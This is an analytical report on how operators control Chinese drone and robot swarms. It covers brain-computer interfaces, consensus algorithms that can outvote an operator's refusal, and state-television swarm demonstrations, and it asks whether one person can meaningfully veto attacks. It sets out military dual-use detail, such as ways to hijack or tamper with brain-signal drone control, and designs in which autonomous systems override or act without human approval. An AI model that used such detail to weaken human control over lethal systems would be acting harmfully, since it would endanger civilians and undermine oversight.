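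Dai and Zhang propose a BCI for drone defence that would treat an operator's attention as a command. About a third of a second after a person notices something important, the EEG often shows a wave called the P300. When an operator saw an unauthorised drone, the BCI would detect the P300 and the system would automatically start a countermeasure such as radio jamming. This could save time against a fast-moving drone. However, the P300 shows only that something caught the operator's attention. An operator who recognised the drone as harmless could produce the same wave, and the jamming might start before they could object.

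### Who else could send the signal?

A BCI adds new points of attack to a drone system. Dai and Zhang warn that an attacker could intercept or alter unencrypted brain signals on the way to the computer. As with any drone, an attacker might also hijack the radio link or feed the drone false satellite positions. Electromagnetic interference, deliberate or not, can degrade the EEG.

An attacker could misuse a flicker-based system without understanding brain signals. The software keeps a list that links each flicker frequency to an option. Someone who swapped two entries could send the camera to the wrong vehicle even when the system decoded the operator's choice correctly. The operator could stop this only if the display showed what the system had selected and left enough time to cancel it.

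Dai and Zhang recommend encrypting brain signals all the way from the headset to the drone. They also suggest checking each decoded command against the operator's expected behaviour and switching to manual control if the two differ too much. That check could stop a forged command, but it might also block a genuine one in an emergency, when operators are most likely to do something unusual. In case control fails altogether, they recommend a preset safe route for the drone and a physical switch to cut the connection.

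They also make it hard to assign blame if interference or a decoding error causes a brain-controlled drone to injure someone. Investigators can at least establish whether an operator pressed a button, but to check a BCI command they would need the raw EEG, the list of frequencies and a record of what was on the screen. Even then, they could show only that the signal matched one option better than the others.

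## Can a brain signal change a plan the robots have agreed on?

In the brain-computer experiments described so far, the operator picked a place or a vehicle and the machines responded. Researchers at NUDT have also studied the reverse, in which the robots first agree on a plan and the operator then accepts it or picks another through a BCI. The operator's choice can change the plan but doesn't always, because the software counts it as one opinion among several.

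### How robots come to agree on a bad plan

Each robot in a group without a central controller keeps a "world model", its own estimate of what is around it and where. The National University of Defense Technology's patent *Brain-computer interface based method and system for human-multirobot shared control* (2020) attributes differences between these models to sensor errors, worn parts and late messages between robots. Robots with different world models work out different plans, so the group needs a way to settle on one.

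Robots can agree on a bad plan. Suppose three robots have to choose between a fire to the north and a more dangerous one to the south, but two of them have dirty cameras and underestimate the southern fire. If the group follows the majority, all three go north. When the NUDT team tested its method in 2021, it accepted that the agreed plan might not be the best one and brought in a person to catch such mistakes.

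The patent describes its intended settings as highly dynamic and "highly confrontational". That description fits combat, but also robot football, for which several of the inventors had helped build a simulator.

### The arithmetic of agreement

The NUDT team's robots reach agreement through opinion dynamics, mathematical models that social scientists developed to study how people in a group influence one another. Roboticists now use these models too. *Constraint-Induced Redistribution of Social Influence in Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites recent work that applies them to steering robots around moving people and dividing tasks within a swarm.

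An "opinion" here is only a number. In the fire example, 1 could mean complete confidence in going north first and 0 complete confidence in going south first. In the simplest model, every robot repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers:

**xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)**

Here xᵢ(t) is robot i's opinion after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight robot i gives to robot j's opinion. Each robot's weights, including the one it gives to its own opinion, are zero or more and add up to 1.

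Say the three robots start at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Each gives half the weight to its own opinion and a quarter to each of the others. After one round, the first robot's opinion is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.675. The opinions soon converge on 0.6, the average of the starting values. Since 0.6 is above one half, the robots go north.

Now the operator rejects this plan and chooses south. The software adds the operator to the model as a fourth member, or node, with an opinion of 0, and restarts from the robots' original numbers. Each member gives half the weight to its own opinion and a sixth to each of the other three.

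| Round | Robots alone (1, 2, 3) | With the operator (1, 2, 3, operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.20, 0 |
| 1 | 0.68, 0.63, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.53, 0.37, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.61, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.42, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.59 | 0.47, 0.46, 0.44, 0.43 |
| Eventually | 0.60, so north | 0.45, so south |

The operator changed the outcome, but only because the robots initially disagreed. If they had started at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average including the operator would have been 0.6, and they would have gone north against the operator's wishes.

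### When the robots can overrule the operator

An operator with the same weight as each robot loses influence as the group grows. If n robots have an average opinion of m, adding an operator at 0 lowers the average to mn / (n + 1). The operator can therefore change the plan only if m is below (n + 1) / (2n). That limit is 0.67 for three robots, 0.55 for ten and 0.505 for a hundred, so with a hundred robots the operator could change only a plan on which they were almost evenly split.

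Designers can avoid this by giving the operator a fixed share, h, of the final result, however many robots there are. The final opinion is then (1 − h)m, where m is the robots' average, and the operator prevails when h is greater than 1 − 0.5/m. If the robots' average were 0.8, the operator would need a share above 37.5%. The operator would need more than half to be sure of prevailing even when every robot is completely confident.

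Another solution is to fix the operator's number at 0 while the robots continue to average. In the table it drifts from 0 to 0.45, although the operator hasn't changed their mind, because the rule averages it like any other opinion. If it stayed at 0, then with the weights in the example the robots' average would fall by a sixth in every round, from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.42, and eventually approach 0. Even an operator with a small weight would get their way if the robots exchanged opinions for long enough.

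Some versions of opinion dynamics would have the opposite effect. In a "bounded-confidence" model, each member ignores opinions too far from its own, so the more strongly an operator disagreed with the robots, the fewer of them the operator would influence. If the limit were 0.3, the operator at 0 would influence only the robot at 0.2, and the robots at 0.9 and 0.7 would respond only to each other.

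NUDT's researchers reasoned that the operator may be wrong and that the BCI may misread the operator. The robots therefore add the operator's choice to the model and calculate the plan again, instead of simply obeying. The new plan can go against the operator's choice unless the designers give the operator a decisive weight.

### An approval is final but a refusal is not

The patent sets out the order of events:

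1. Each robot works out a plan from its own world model and sends it to a designated node, which can be one of the robots or a control terminal.
2. That node merges the plans into a single recommendation and sends it to the operator.
3. The BCI detects whether the operator approves. If so, the recommendation becomes the final plan.
4. If not, the operator selects a different plan through the BCI.
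5. The node merges the operator's plan with the robots' original ones, and the robots carry out the result.

The designated node gives the operator a single place to approve the group's plan before it starts, which NUDT's 2019 drone swarm lacked.

An approval makes the plan final at once, whereas a refusal only triggers another calculation, which may produce the same plan again. The procedure can therefore correct a BCI error only when the software mistakes a "yes" for a "no", because the new calculation can still restore a good plan based on the robots' own opinions. If the software mistakes a "no" for a "yes", the bad plan becomes final with no further check.

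Such errors are common enough to matter. *Combination of Augmented Reality Based Brain-Computer Interface and EyeTracking* (2024) tested a way of sending commands to a group of robots. The software recognised 90.67% of commands on average, so it got about one in eleven wrong.

The NUDT team tested its method in a simulator built on Gazebo, a widely used robot simulation program. The person and robots together chose the correct plan significantly more often than either did alone. They also did better than traditional methods of human-robot interaction and other models for reaching agreement. According to a project description under GitHub's *shared control* topic, apparently of the same simulator, the operator wears an Emotiv Epoc, a consumer EEG headset, and can take control of a single robot at any time. That might let an operator whose preferred plan was not chosen hold one robot back.

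### Why a compromise can beat both sides

A group of robots can do better by sometimes ignoring the operator who is there to correct it. A simplified example with invented figures shows how. Suppose there are two possible plans, and each of three robots picks the better one 65% of the time. The operator judges correctly 80% of the time, and the BCI reads the operator's choice correctly 90% of the time. The robots then receive the correct choice in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. The second term covers cases where the operator is wrong but a BCI error reverses the choice.

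If everyone's errors are independent, the best weight for a vote that is correct with probability p is ln[p / (1 − p)], which is 1.05 for the operator and 0.62 for each robot. The operator outweighs any single robot, and the operator and one robot together outweigh the other two. But if all three robots disagree with the operator, their combined weight of 1.86 should overrule the operator.

| Who decides | Correct plans |
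|---|---|
| Majority of the three robots | 72% |
| Operator, through the BCI | 74% |
| Both, with the best weights | 78% |

So the NUDT result is plausible, but the gain depends on the errors being independent. Robots with the same type of camera, looking through the same smoke, will often make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all three are always right or wrong together. The software would still count them as three votes, so they would overrule the operator whenever they disagreed with the operator. The group would then be correct only 65% of the time, less often than if it obeyed the operator.

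The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Even if errors are independent, the robots would overrule the operator wrongly in about 3% of decisions and rightly in about 7%. This is a good trade if a mistake means a trip to the wrong fire. It's much harder to defend if the operator was refusing an attack, because the 3% would include attacks that went ahead against a correct refusal.

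### Foraging and firefighting

The team's *A Shared Control Framework for Human-Multirobot Foraging With Brain-Computer Interface* (2021) applies the same idea to foraging, in which robots search an area for objects and collect them. The robots again agree on an opinion. The operator, drawing on experience of where to look, accepts it or expresses a different one through the BCI, and the software adds that opinion as a new node. In simulation, this was markedly more efficient than leaving the foraging to the robots or the person alone, or using traditional methods of interaction.

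Firefighting is harder to handle with a single vote because the robots have to keep moving while the person's intentions change. For this task, *Shared Control Based on a Brain-Computer Interface for Human-Multirobot Cooperation* (2021) uses two layers. The upper layer uses an "intention field" to combine the person's and the robots' intentions into a shared intention. The lower layer turns this into movement by blending three velocities, one each for following the shared intention, keeping the formation and avoiding obstacles.

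In its simplest form, such a blend is a weighted sum:

**v = a·v(intention) + b·v(formation) + c·v(obstacles)**

For example, the shared intention might be for a robot to drive east at 1 metre per second, while the formation rule gives a velocity of 0.5 metres per second to the north because the robot has fallen out of line. If a and b are both 1 and there is no obstacle nearby, the robot drives mainly east and slightly north. If a wall then appears to the east, the obstacle term can slow the robot or turn it aside, even though the operator still wants it to go east.

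The operator therefore helps decide where the robots go, while the robots control their own spacing and avoid collisions. The researchers tested the method in simulation and in practical experiments, and reported that the robots completed all their tasks efficiently and safely. They argued that combining human and robot control avoids the weaknesses of relying on either alone.

Even when a person's choice prevails in the upper layer, they can't be sure what an individual robot will do, because the lower layer may change it. If the change is only a detour around a wall, a BCI user would want it, since steering each robot around each obstacle by brain signals would be exhausting.

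### One person's path, spread through the group

In their 2025 paper *HI-GVF*, Zhu and colleagues object to two features of earlier shared control. In many systems, the person controls a leader that the other robots follow, which limits what the followers can do by themselves. The person also has to help control the robots' motion directly, which is tiring. The NUDT team instead has the operator specify a path and lets the robots do the driving.

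The path becomes a guiding vector field, the map of arrows that directs the robots. For a straight path, the usual form of such a field is

**v = t − k·e·n**

where t is an arrow of length 1 along the path, n is an arrow of length 1 pointing directly away from it, e is the robot's distance from the path, and k sets how strongly the field pulls the robot back. With k at 0.5, a robot two metres from the path gets equal pushes forward and towards the path, so it approaches at 45 degrees. Half a metre away, the push towards the path is only a quarter as strong as the push forward, and the robot approaches at about 14 degrees. Once it is on the path, it simply follows it.

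The operator's path goes to one robot first and spreads from there to the rest. This takes time when robots exchange messages only with their neighbours. If ten robots stood in a line and the first received the path, the tenth would receive it only after nine exchanges. Zhu and colleagues therefore add an intention field, which merges the operator's intention with the robots' own and helps it spread faster. A final step slightly corrects each robot's velocity to prevent collisions.

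This design reduces the operator's work, but the operator has to send a new path through one particular robot. If an enemy destroyed or jammed that robot before it passed the path on, the others might never receive it. The designers of a military version would probably want the operator to be able to send paths through several robots and see which robots had received the latest one.

Zhu and colleagues again used firefighting as the example, with the person giving input through a BCI, a muscle-signal wristband and an eye tracker. They compared fire losses with and without the person's involvement, including a case where the person changed the targets' priority. They concluded that the method improved the team's performance. They don't say how many people took part, so it's unclear how much the benefit depends on the operator's skill.

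The operator in this system also has a separate view from a drone. It could show a fire that the ground robots' sensors have missed, which would give the operator a reason to disagree with the robots.

### Driving several robots directly

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology have taken nearly the opposite approach, using brain signals at the "servo level" to control how the robots move rather than which plan they follow. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-Controlled Multi-Robot at Servo-Control Level Based on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, let a person control the direction, speed and formation of a leader and its follower robots. They wanted to help people with disabilities, who could, for example, drive a brain-controlled wheelchair as the leader while the followers carried their belongings.

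The system uses model predictive control. Several times a second, this type of controller uses fresh data to predict where the robots would go over the next few moments under different commands. It then picks the command closest to what the user wants that doesn't break a safety limit, such as a minimum distance from a wall. Yang and colleagues built a physical system, tested it with people, and found that the robots followed the users' intended direction, speed and formation while staying safe.

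Zhao, Li and colleagues had also used brain signals to move several robots in an earlier project, *Brain-Machine Interfacing-Based Teleoperation of Multiple Coordinated Mobile Robots* (2017). Their system showed the operator remote images of the robots' surroundings and turned the brain's visual responses into commands that moved the robots to bring the current view closer to a goal image.

The Beijing group has since included aircraft. *Adaptive Model Prediction Control Framework With Game Theory* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-controlled system that combines air and ground vehicles. Its decoder produces probabilities rather than just a single command, so the controller can account for how certain the reading is. In tests of following a set course and avoiding obstacles, the method improved performance and reduced the operator's workload. The group's patent on a hybrid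 brain-computer system for air and ground robots, *Mixed brain-computer interaction system and method oriented to air-ground cooperative robot control* (Bi, Lian and colleagues, 2026), followed in May 2026.

| System | What the person decides | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
| NUDT, choice of plan and foraging | Whether to accept the robots' plan, and which to prefer instead | The final calculation, and all movement |
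| NUDT, firefighting in 2021 | Part of a shared intention | Formation and obstacle avoidance |
| Zhu and colleagues, firefighting in 2025 | A path | Following the path, passing it on and avoiding collisions |
| Yang and colleagues, wheelchair and followers | Direction, speed and formation | Safety limits and the followers' motion |

Both groups' software can override the operator, but for different reasons. The Beijing controller changes a command that would break a safety limit, which is fairly easy to predict and explain. NUDT's consensus method can reject the operator's choice because too many robots favour another plan. The operator might not know beforehand how much disagreement there is unless the display shows each robot's opinion as well as the merged recommendation.

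Servo-level control gives a person much more immediate influence and makes a wrong command easier to correct with the next one. However, it needs continuous attention, which is reasonable to expect of someone moving through their own home but not of an operator with dozens of drones.

### What is a veto worth?

No operator in the NUDT tests was asked to approve or refuse an attack. The Chinese patent *Mobile robot formation control system and method based on brain-computer interface* lists army combat among its main uses, but it describes a person stepping in to change a search path, restore order in a formation or respond to danger. A group plan could still include an attack, and the NUDT method would then let the operator object before the attack began.

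The value of that chance depends on what the operator can see. In the example of the two fires, the operator might see only a map that the software has built from the robots' sensors, with a small fire to the south and a large one to the north. An operator who reasons perfectly from this map will approve the plan to go north, because the plan follows from the map. The approval confirms that the software has reasoned correctly from its data, but not that the data are right.

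The operator can do better with some independent information, such as a separate camera, like the drone view in the 2025 system, or a radio call from someone on the ground. Background knowledge helps too, since a person may know that the small southern fire is next to a fuel depot. NUDT's researchers meant this kind of help when they wrote of relying on human experience and knowledge. Showing the operator how far the robots disagree would also be useful, because a 2–1 split is a reason to look again and a single merged recommendation hides it.

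Even if the operator can see everything, opinion dynamics handles a refusal badly when the operator's objection isn't about whether the plan will work. The method treats each opinion as an estimate of which plan will work best, and averaging makes sense for estimates. But an operator may agree with the robots that an attack would destroy the truck and still refuse it because there are children nearby. If the software averages that refusal with the robots' preferences for attacking, it wrongly treats the objection as another estimate of how well the plan would work.

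A designer could fix this by separating the refusal from the choice of an alternative. When the operator rejected a plan, the software would remove it, and the robots could then combine their opinions with the operator's to choose among the remaining plans. They might still overrule the operator's preference for a particular route or fire, but they could not bring back the rejected plan. A false "no" from the BCI would sometimes block a good plan, which is acceptable when the aim is to avoid an unwanted attack but could be harmful in a rescue.

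The operator would also need to see the result of the second calculation before the robots acted on it. In the patent's procedure, the robots carry out that result directly, so an operator who refused a plan might have to watch where the robots go to find out whether the refusal worked.

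## Which of these interfaces appear in the swarms China has shown?

In 2026, Chinese state television presented two large drone swarms, one from NUDT and one from the state-owned defence electronics group CETC. It reported that a single person could control the whole swarm in each case. The only interface in the published descriptions is a screen with people in front of it. Neither the broadcaster nor reporters covering the swarms mention an EEG cap, a muscle-sensing wristband or orders in ordinary speech.

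Television coverage is a poor guide to how a console works, though. Editors cut the footage, engineers describe what a system can do as well as what it did in the demonstration, and foreign writers guess at what is missing. The footage, official claims and guesses support different conclusions, so it helps to keep them separate.

### One soldier and more than 200 drones

Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, date the first broadcast to 20 January 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV released details of an NUDT swarm test. English accounts of the broadcast are second-hand. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) relays a report on it from Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, so the wording has been translated and has passed through two newsrooms.

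Rediff describes pictures of researchers watching the live status of several drones on a screen. It doesn't describe anyone giving an order, so its description shows monitoring but not commanding. Because more than one person was watching, the pictures don't demonstrate the claim about a single operator, though they don't contradict it.

The official claim is that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles, but Rediff does not report how many drones were in the air during the filmed part, or how many people prepared and supervised them. The number is not new, as *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists fixed-wing swarm flights of 67, 119 and 200 drones in 2016 and 2017.

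In 2026 CCTV emphasized how much the drones do by themselves. Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT, told the broadcaster that every drone carries an intelligent algorithm and that the drones form a swarm by connecting and negotiating with one another. Each can switch between reconnaissance, distraction and strike, so a drone that takes off as a scout may later attack. Rediff doesn't report whether an operator has to approve the change or would even see it on the screen. The change would be easy to miss among five readings from each of 200 drones, or 1,000 numbers.

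We can largely only infer what the soldier does. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) argues that "controlling" a swarm from one screen typically means acting as a mission commander, who sets objectives and monitors progress while software handles flight paths, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. This is plausible and matches the 2019 design, in which the operator chose a mission and an area and the aircraft handled the rest. But DroneXL bases its argument on how such systems usually work, not on anything the soldier did on camera. The site also suspects that the test took place in clear weather over terrain the team had mapped beforehand. If so, the conditions were easy, and the test is weak evidence of how well the screen would work for an operator whose drones were failing or under fire.

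### Atlas, from launch to impact

CETC's Atlas system is better documented because CCTV published its own English description and shot list. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) is dated 25 March and accompanies a 79-second clip. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Swarm-2 had appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, but CCTV called the new clip the first demonstration of the full process.

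At a test range, CETC set up three targets that looked alike, one of them representing a command vehicle. Atlas scouted the area, picked out the command vehicle without help and launched drones, one of which struck it. The clip includes these views of the people and the console:

- an operator at work, though CCTV doesn't say what the operator is doing
- screens with the test range and the swarm
- a screen with the "designated target"
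- the view from the attacking drone's own camera as it closes in

The accounts of the NUDT test don't include the last two details. Somebody in the command vehicle, or wherever the screens were, could see which target had been designated and watch the drone approach it. CCTV doesn't explain whether "designated" means that an operator marked the target or only that the software drew a box around it.

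Zhang Wei, a CETC engineer providing the commentary, announces that the swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike" next. The drone then locks on, and Zhang wonders aloud whether it will hit. So at least one person knew beforehand that the strike was coming and what the target was. Zhang doesn't mention asking anyone for permission, and CCTV doesn't describe any approval at any stage.

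That omission is weak evidence, because an approval might take one click and an editor could easily have left it out of such a short film. Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds, so launching its full load of 48 would take 141 seconds from the first drone to the last. That is almost twice the length of the clip, so CCTV evidently showed only selected moments. Still, a company that wanted to advertise careful human control could have used five seconds of the clip to show it, and CETC's engineer stressed autonomy instead.

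The order of events is also unclear, which makes it hard to tell where a person could have stepped in. In CCTV's written account, Atlas identifies the command vehicle and then opens the launcher. In that order, a crew could check the identification before deciding whether to launch. But Zhang credits the swarm with the identification, which suggests that some drones were already in the air, and the shot list begins with a launch. Perhaps scouts went up first and attackers followed. CCTV does explain that before launch, crews can set the type and order of the drones, for example sending reconnaissance aircraft ahead or jamming aircraft before the attackers. This gives people a real say in how a mission unfolds, but CCTV doesn't describe the screen or menu for doing it.

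CCTV reports one successful identification from among three targets, and software picking at random would have been right a third of the time. CETC may have run many more trials, but viewers can't judge from the film how often an operator would need to correct the machine.

### Ninety-six kites on one string

According to the Chinese text from CCTV's military channel, one technician can easily control 96 drones, like one person holding nearly a hundred kites by a single string. The comparison implies, perhaps unintentionally, that the technician can direct the drones as a group but not individually, since a single string can pull in or let out all the kites but can't move just one.

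CCTV's texts give 96 drones as the most one operator can control, but don't say that 96 flew at the range. Two full Swarm-2 vehicles carry exactly that many, and SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* infers that two launchers feed one control point. EurAsian Times (2026) applies the limit to the command vehicle instead of the operator. The difference matters because a command vehicle could hold several people, with one directing the swarm and another studying targets. Even in CCTV's version, the operator needs a crew to drive, load and maintain three kinds of vehicle.

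Other writers have added details about the interface that CCTV's texts don't contain. Gramegna (2026), in *China's Atlas System*, says the operator uses a tablet. According to Defaiya's *China Unveils 96-Unit Autonomous Kill Chain Drone Swarm with 3-Second Launch Speed* (2026), the operator's side can reassign drones mid-mission. Both claims are plausible, since a tablet was one of the three stations NUDT built in 2019, and a swarm that negotiates its own tasks should be able to accept new ones. If Defaiya is right, the operator has more than minimal control over the swarm. But until CETC or CCTV confirms these details, they are a poor basis for judging what an operator can do.

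### What happens without a signal

Both developers boast about how their drones cope with jamming. Their claims differ in how far they go.

Xiang told CCTV that NUDT had tested an anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference, and that drones carrying it can still plan their own paths and search an area together. Rediff doesn't report what the drones would do if they found something. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that the drones cooperate even after losing communication with the operator. This goes beyond Xiang's quoted words, since interference can weaken a link without cutting it, and a drone with a weak link might still receive a short order to return.

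*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes CETC's engineers as saying in a state television video that "even with zero signal" the drones know how to complete the mission together, and that they can operate without human control. This would be a useful safeguard against losing aircraft during a search, but it could also let the drones finish a strike on whatever the swarm identifies when nobody can contact them. The engineers' quoted words could apply to either kind of mission.

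It is also uncertain how much of this works today. An English transcript on FindTube, apparently of a state television programme about the swarm, describes completing tasks without communication signals as still a goal. Hosford thinks that similar claims from China's civilian drone industry lend CETC some credibility. The civilian claims do show that many Chinese engineers are working on the problem, but they are advertising, as CETC's are, so they don't confirm what CETC says.

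The table sets out what is known about each swarm.

| | NUDT, January 2026 | Atlas, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screens in the pictures | Live status of several drones | Test range, swarm, chosen target and the view from an attacking drone |
| People in the pictures | Researchers watching a screen | An operator at work and an engineer commenting |
| Official claim about control | One person for more than 200 drones | One person for up to 96 drones |
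| Approval of a target | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Official claim about lost or jammed signals | Drones plan paths and keep searching | Drones complete the mission together |
| Outside inference about the operator | Sets objectives and monitors | Uses a tablet and can reassign drones |

### CETC's five capabilities

CETC gave its own account of what makes a good swarm six months after the Atlas film. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarises the article for the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper. CETC warns readers not to be dazzled by hundreds of drones flying together, because looking impressive isn't the same as being effective in combat. It proposes judging a swarm by five capabilities, and it reports both progress and gaps in each:

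- **Survivability:** Swarms of identical drones can recover by themselves from losses, broken links and interference. Mixed groups of different machines find this harder when an enemy is jamming them.
- **Situational awareness:** Several drones can pool their data to pick out targets, recognise camouflage and fix positions. They still have trouble with small targets in cluttered surroundings.
- **Planning and decision-making:** Large fixed-wing swarms can change formation, plan paths and reallocate tasks. Engineers are still exploring how a swarm should adapt its tactics to an opponent.
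- **Mission execution:** Swarms can support a whole operation, from reconnaissance through the strike to an assessment of the damage. Coordination between air, ground and sea vehicles, and with several armed services, is less advanced.
- **Autonomous learning and evolution:** Swarms now improve through trial and error and simulated contests, but can't yet keep developing entirely on their own while in operation.

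Neither the list nor the research priorities Liang reports include operator control. Those priorities are autonomous coordination, integrating different machines and resisting jamming. CETC does call for common "interface protocols", but it means standards that let different companies' equipment work together.

The omission does not show that Atlas lacks human control, since an article about what makes a swarm effective might not mention how it is controlled. CETC may also have placed the operator under planning and decision-making, or Liang may have cut a passage on the subject when condensing the article. The omission does indicate how CETC wants customers and the public to compare swarms. A swarm could score well on all five counts while its operator struggled to tell what it was about to attack, and a better console for judging targets would not in itself raise the score.

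One of the gaps CETC admits is in recognizing small objects in cluttered settings, which might be a person beside a wall or a motorcycle in a market. Software is most likely to need a human check in these cases, so an interface designed with this weakness in mind would give the operator a clear image and time to examine it.

### The people who connect the laboratory and the field

Xiang, who explained NUDT's 2026 swarm test on television, also co-wrote the 2019 paper on the swarm's architecture and was the corresponding author of the university's 2023 review of brain-controlled drones. The university's swarm engineers therefore know the research on brain control well, so a lack of contact between departments can't explain why the broadcast showed no headset.

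The 2019 work is a much closer match. Both swarms consist of fixed-wing drones that divide tasks among themselves while people watch from the ground. It is reasonable to think that one grew out of the other, though any large swarm would need these features, for the reasons DroneXL gives. Nothing Xiang reportedly said in January resembles the brain-control research.

One CETC institute helped build the fibre-optic glove, and CETC's research academy took part in the review of crewed-uncrewed teaming. Atlas comes from a different part of the group, the Intelligent Technology Research Institute. CETC is a large conglomerate, so a glove developed at one institute may never be used with another institute's vehicles.

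The two displayed swarms may also be connected. According to Rediff, a vehicle called Swarm I launched the drones in the NUDT test, and CETC's launcher is Swarm-2. The names suggest a single family of vehicles. If so, NUDT may supply algorithms for equipment that CETC makes, and the two might use similar consoles, but the published accounts don't confirm a connection.

A shared author or company shows only that an idea could have spread. Proof that an interface was adopted would be something like a training manual, a purchase contract or footage of a military unit using the device. The two broadcasts also do not show whether the armed forces have tried gesture or brain control with a swarm out of public view. A university ran the first test and a manufacturer presented the second system, so neither was a demonstration by an ordinary military unit.

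### How serious is the brain-control research?

The broadest survey of the Chinese institutions comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined whether Chinese scientists were working towards BCIs that extend the abilities of healthy people. They started with 1,562 papers with Chinese authors, followed leads from the most relevant ones to others, and had two neuroscience experts judge which fitted the topic. The final set contained 663 papers and 114 patents.

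Tianjin University led with 95 papers, counted by the first author's institution. NUDT came tenth with 24, or just under 4% of the total, one behind the Beijing Institute of Technology, where researchers built the brain-controlled scouting drone. Two NUDT scientists, Hu Dewen and Zhou Zongtan, were among the most frequent authors. NUDT is therefore a significant centre for this research, but most of the work happens at civilian universities. Most Chinese BCI researchers list several employers, but NUDT's authors listed only one, so bylines are little help in tracing its work into companies such as CETC.

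Universities provide other links to the defence industry. Hannas and colleagues describe the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that train people for the industry and work on projects of interest to the military without being under its direct command. The group includes the Beijing Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University, whose system turned a rescuer's spoken sentence into a flight plan. Northwestern Polytechnical supplies more employees to the aircraft maker AVIC than any other university. Graduates may bring ideas into industry long before those ideas appear in products.

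Most of the aims Hannas and colleagues found were non-military. Chinese researchers wanted to decode EEG more accurately, help people communicate, recognise emotions and detect fatigue, and some hoped to merge human and machine intelligence. Hannas and colleagues deliberately excluded military applications, though they paid some attention to drone control. Their survey is good evidence of who does the research, but it can't show whether the armed forces have tested any of it.

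Jennifer Wang, one of their two experts, thought the drone papers reflected China's real ambition to use BCIs to find better ways of controlling drones and swarms than existing algorithms provide. The other, the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, wrote that non-invasive brain control of drones, and even of swarms, by healthy people amounted to "gimmicks at this point" because it conveyed much less information and performed much worse than ordinary manual control.

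That was in March 2024, and the decoders have improved since, but they are still slower than a hand. A finger tapping one of nine boxes on a tablet every second, without mistakes, would convey about 190 bits per minute, compared with about 42 for the Wuhan system. An operator who sits in a command vehicle with both hands free has little reason to give up the tablet, so headsets would probably be absent from the two broadcasts even if the laboratory work had gone well.

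Gestures are easier to justify for a soldier on foot, who may not be able to hold a screen, than for an operator inside the vehicle. Neither broadcast showed such a soldier.

Riesenhuber was more positive about using EEG to monitor people, judging that existing data rates were enough to detect attention, fatigue and mental workload. These matter for pilots and drivers, and would matter just as much for someone supervising 96 drones. Brain sensors might therefore be used in a swarm vehicle to monitor the operator before they are used to give orders. Occasional errors would be more acceptable in a headset that only detected drowsiness, because a false alarm would delay the crew by a few seconds, while a misread command could send the swarm to the wrong place.

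## Could one operator approve, redirect or stop individual attacks?

One operator with a tablet could probably approve or refuse attacks that came about a minute apart. The same operator could not judge 200 attacks launched together, because each decision takes time and the targets keep moving. In one Chinese simulation, a pilot authorised each missile launch, but none of the Chinese teams reports testing a command to stop a single attack already under way.

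### Six chances to step in

An attack by a drone has six steps, and a person could in principle act at any of them:

- **Detection:** a sensor picks up something that may be a target.
- **Identification:** a person or the software works out what it is.
- **Target choice:** a person or the software decides to attack it.
- **Assignment:** one drone gets the job.
- **Release:** the drone fires or, if the drone is itself the weapon, starts its final dive.
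- **Abort:** somebody calls off the attack before impact.

The table shows what the operator can do at each step in the best-documented Chinese systems. "Tested" means people tried the action in a simulation or laboratory, and "described" means the developers mention it without reporting a test. "Software" means the software carries out the step, with no reported operator action.

| Interface | Detection | Identification | Target choice | Assignment | Release | Abort |
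|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT ground station, 2019 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Unarmed | Described |
| Speech and sketches, rescue drones | Software | Software | Tested | Tested | Unarmed | Not reported |
| Typed orders, simulated air combat | Described | Not reported | Described | Described | Tested | Not reported |
| Muscle signals and gaze, NUDT table-top robots | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unarmed | Tested, whole group only |
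| Flickering boxes, Wuhan | Software | Software | Tested | Only one drone | Unarmed | Not reported |
| Brain-signal approval of plans, NUDT | Software | Software | Tested | Not reported | Unarmed | Described |
| CETC's Atlas, 2026 | Software | Software | Not reported | Described | Not reported | Not reported |

"Tested" covers very different kinds of target choice. The rescue operators approved a plan before the drones had found anyone. In Wuhan, people picked a particular vehicle on a screen. In NUDT's brain-signal tests, the robots could override the operator's choice. For Atlas, "described" means only that the crew can set the type and order of the drones before launch.

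No operator is reported to help identify targets, although every later decision depends on that identification. If a bus is misidentified as a tank, a pilot could authorise a missile against it without knowing it is a bus.

There is almost as little evidence on aborting. One participant could halt ten table-top robots with a gesture. NUDT's 2019 drones had a manual link for emergencies, and NUDT's robot simulator apparently lets the operator take over a single robot. Any of these controls might interrupt an attack, but nobody has reported trying one for that purpose.

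Redirecting a drone means refusing one target and choosing another. The Wuhan display comes closest, because an operator can move the camera to a different vehicle by looking at a different box. A designer could probably combine that display with the launch authorisation from the air-combat simulation and add an abort button, but giving one person enough time to use these controls would be harder.

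### Two hundred decisions in a row

Suppose an operator has to match each of 200 drones with the right target. Each selection takes three seconds and is correct 90% of the time, and the errors are independent.

- Time: 200 × 3 seconds = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes
- Wrong selections: 200 × 0.1 = 20

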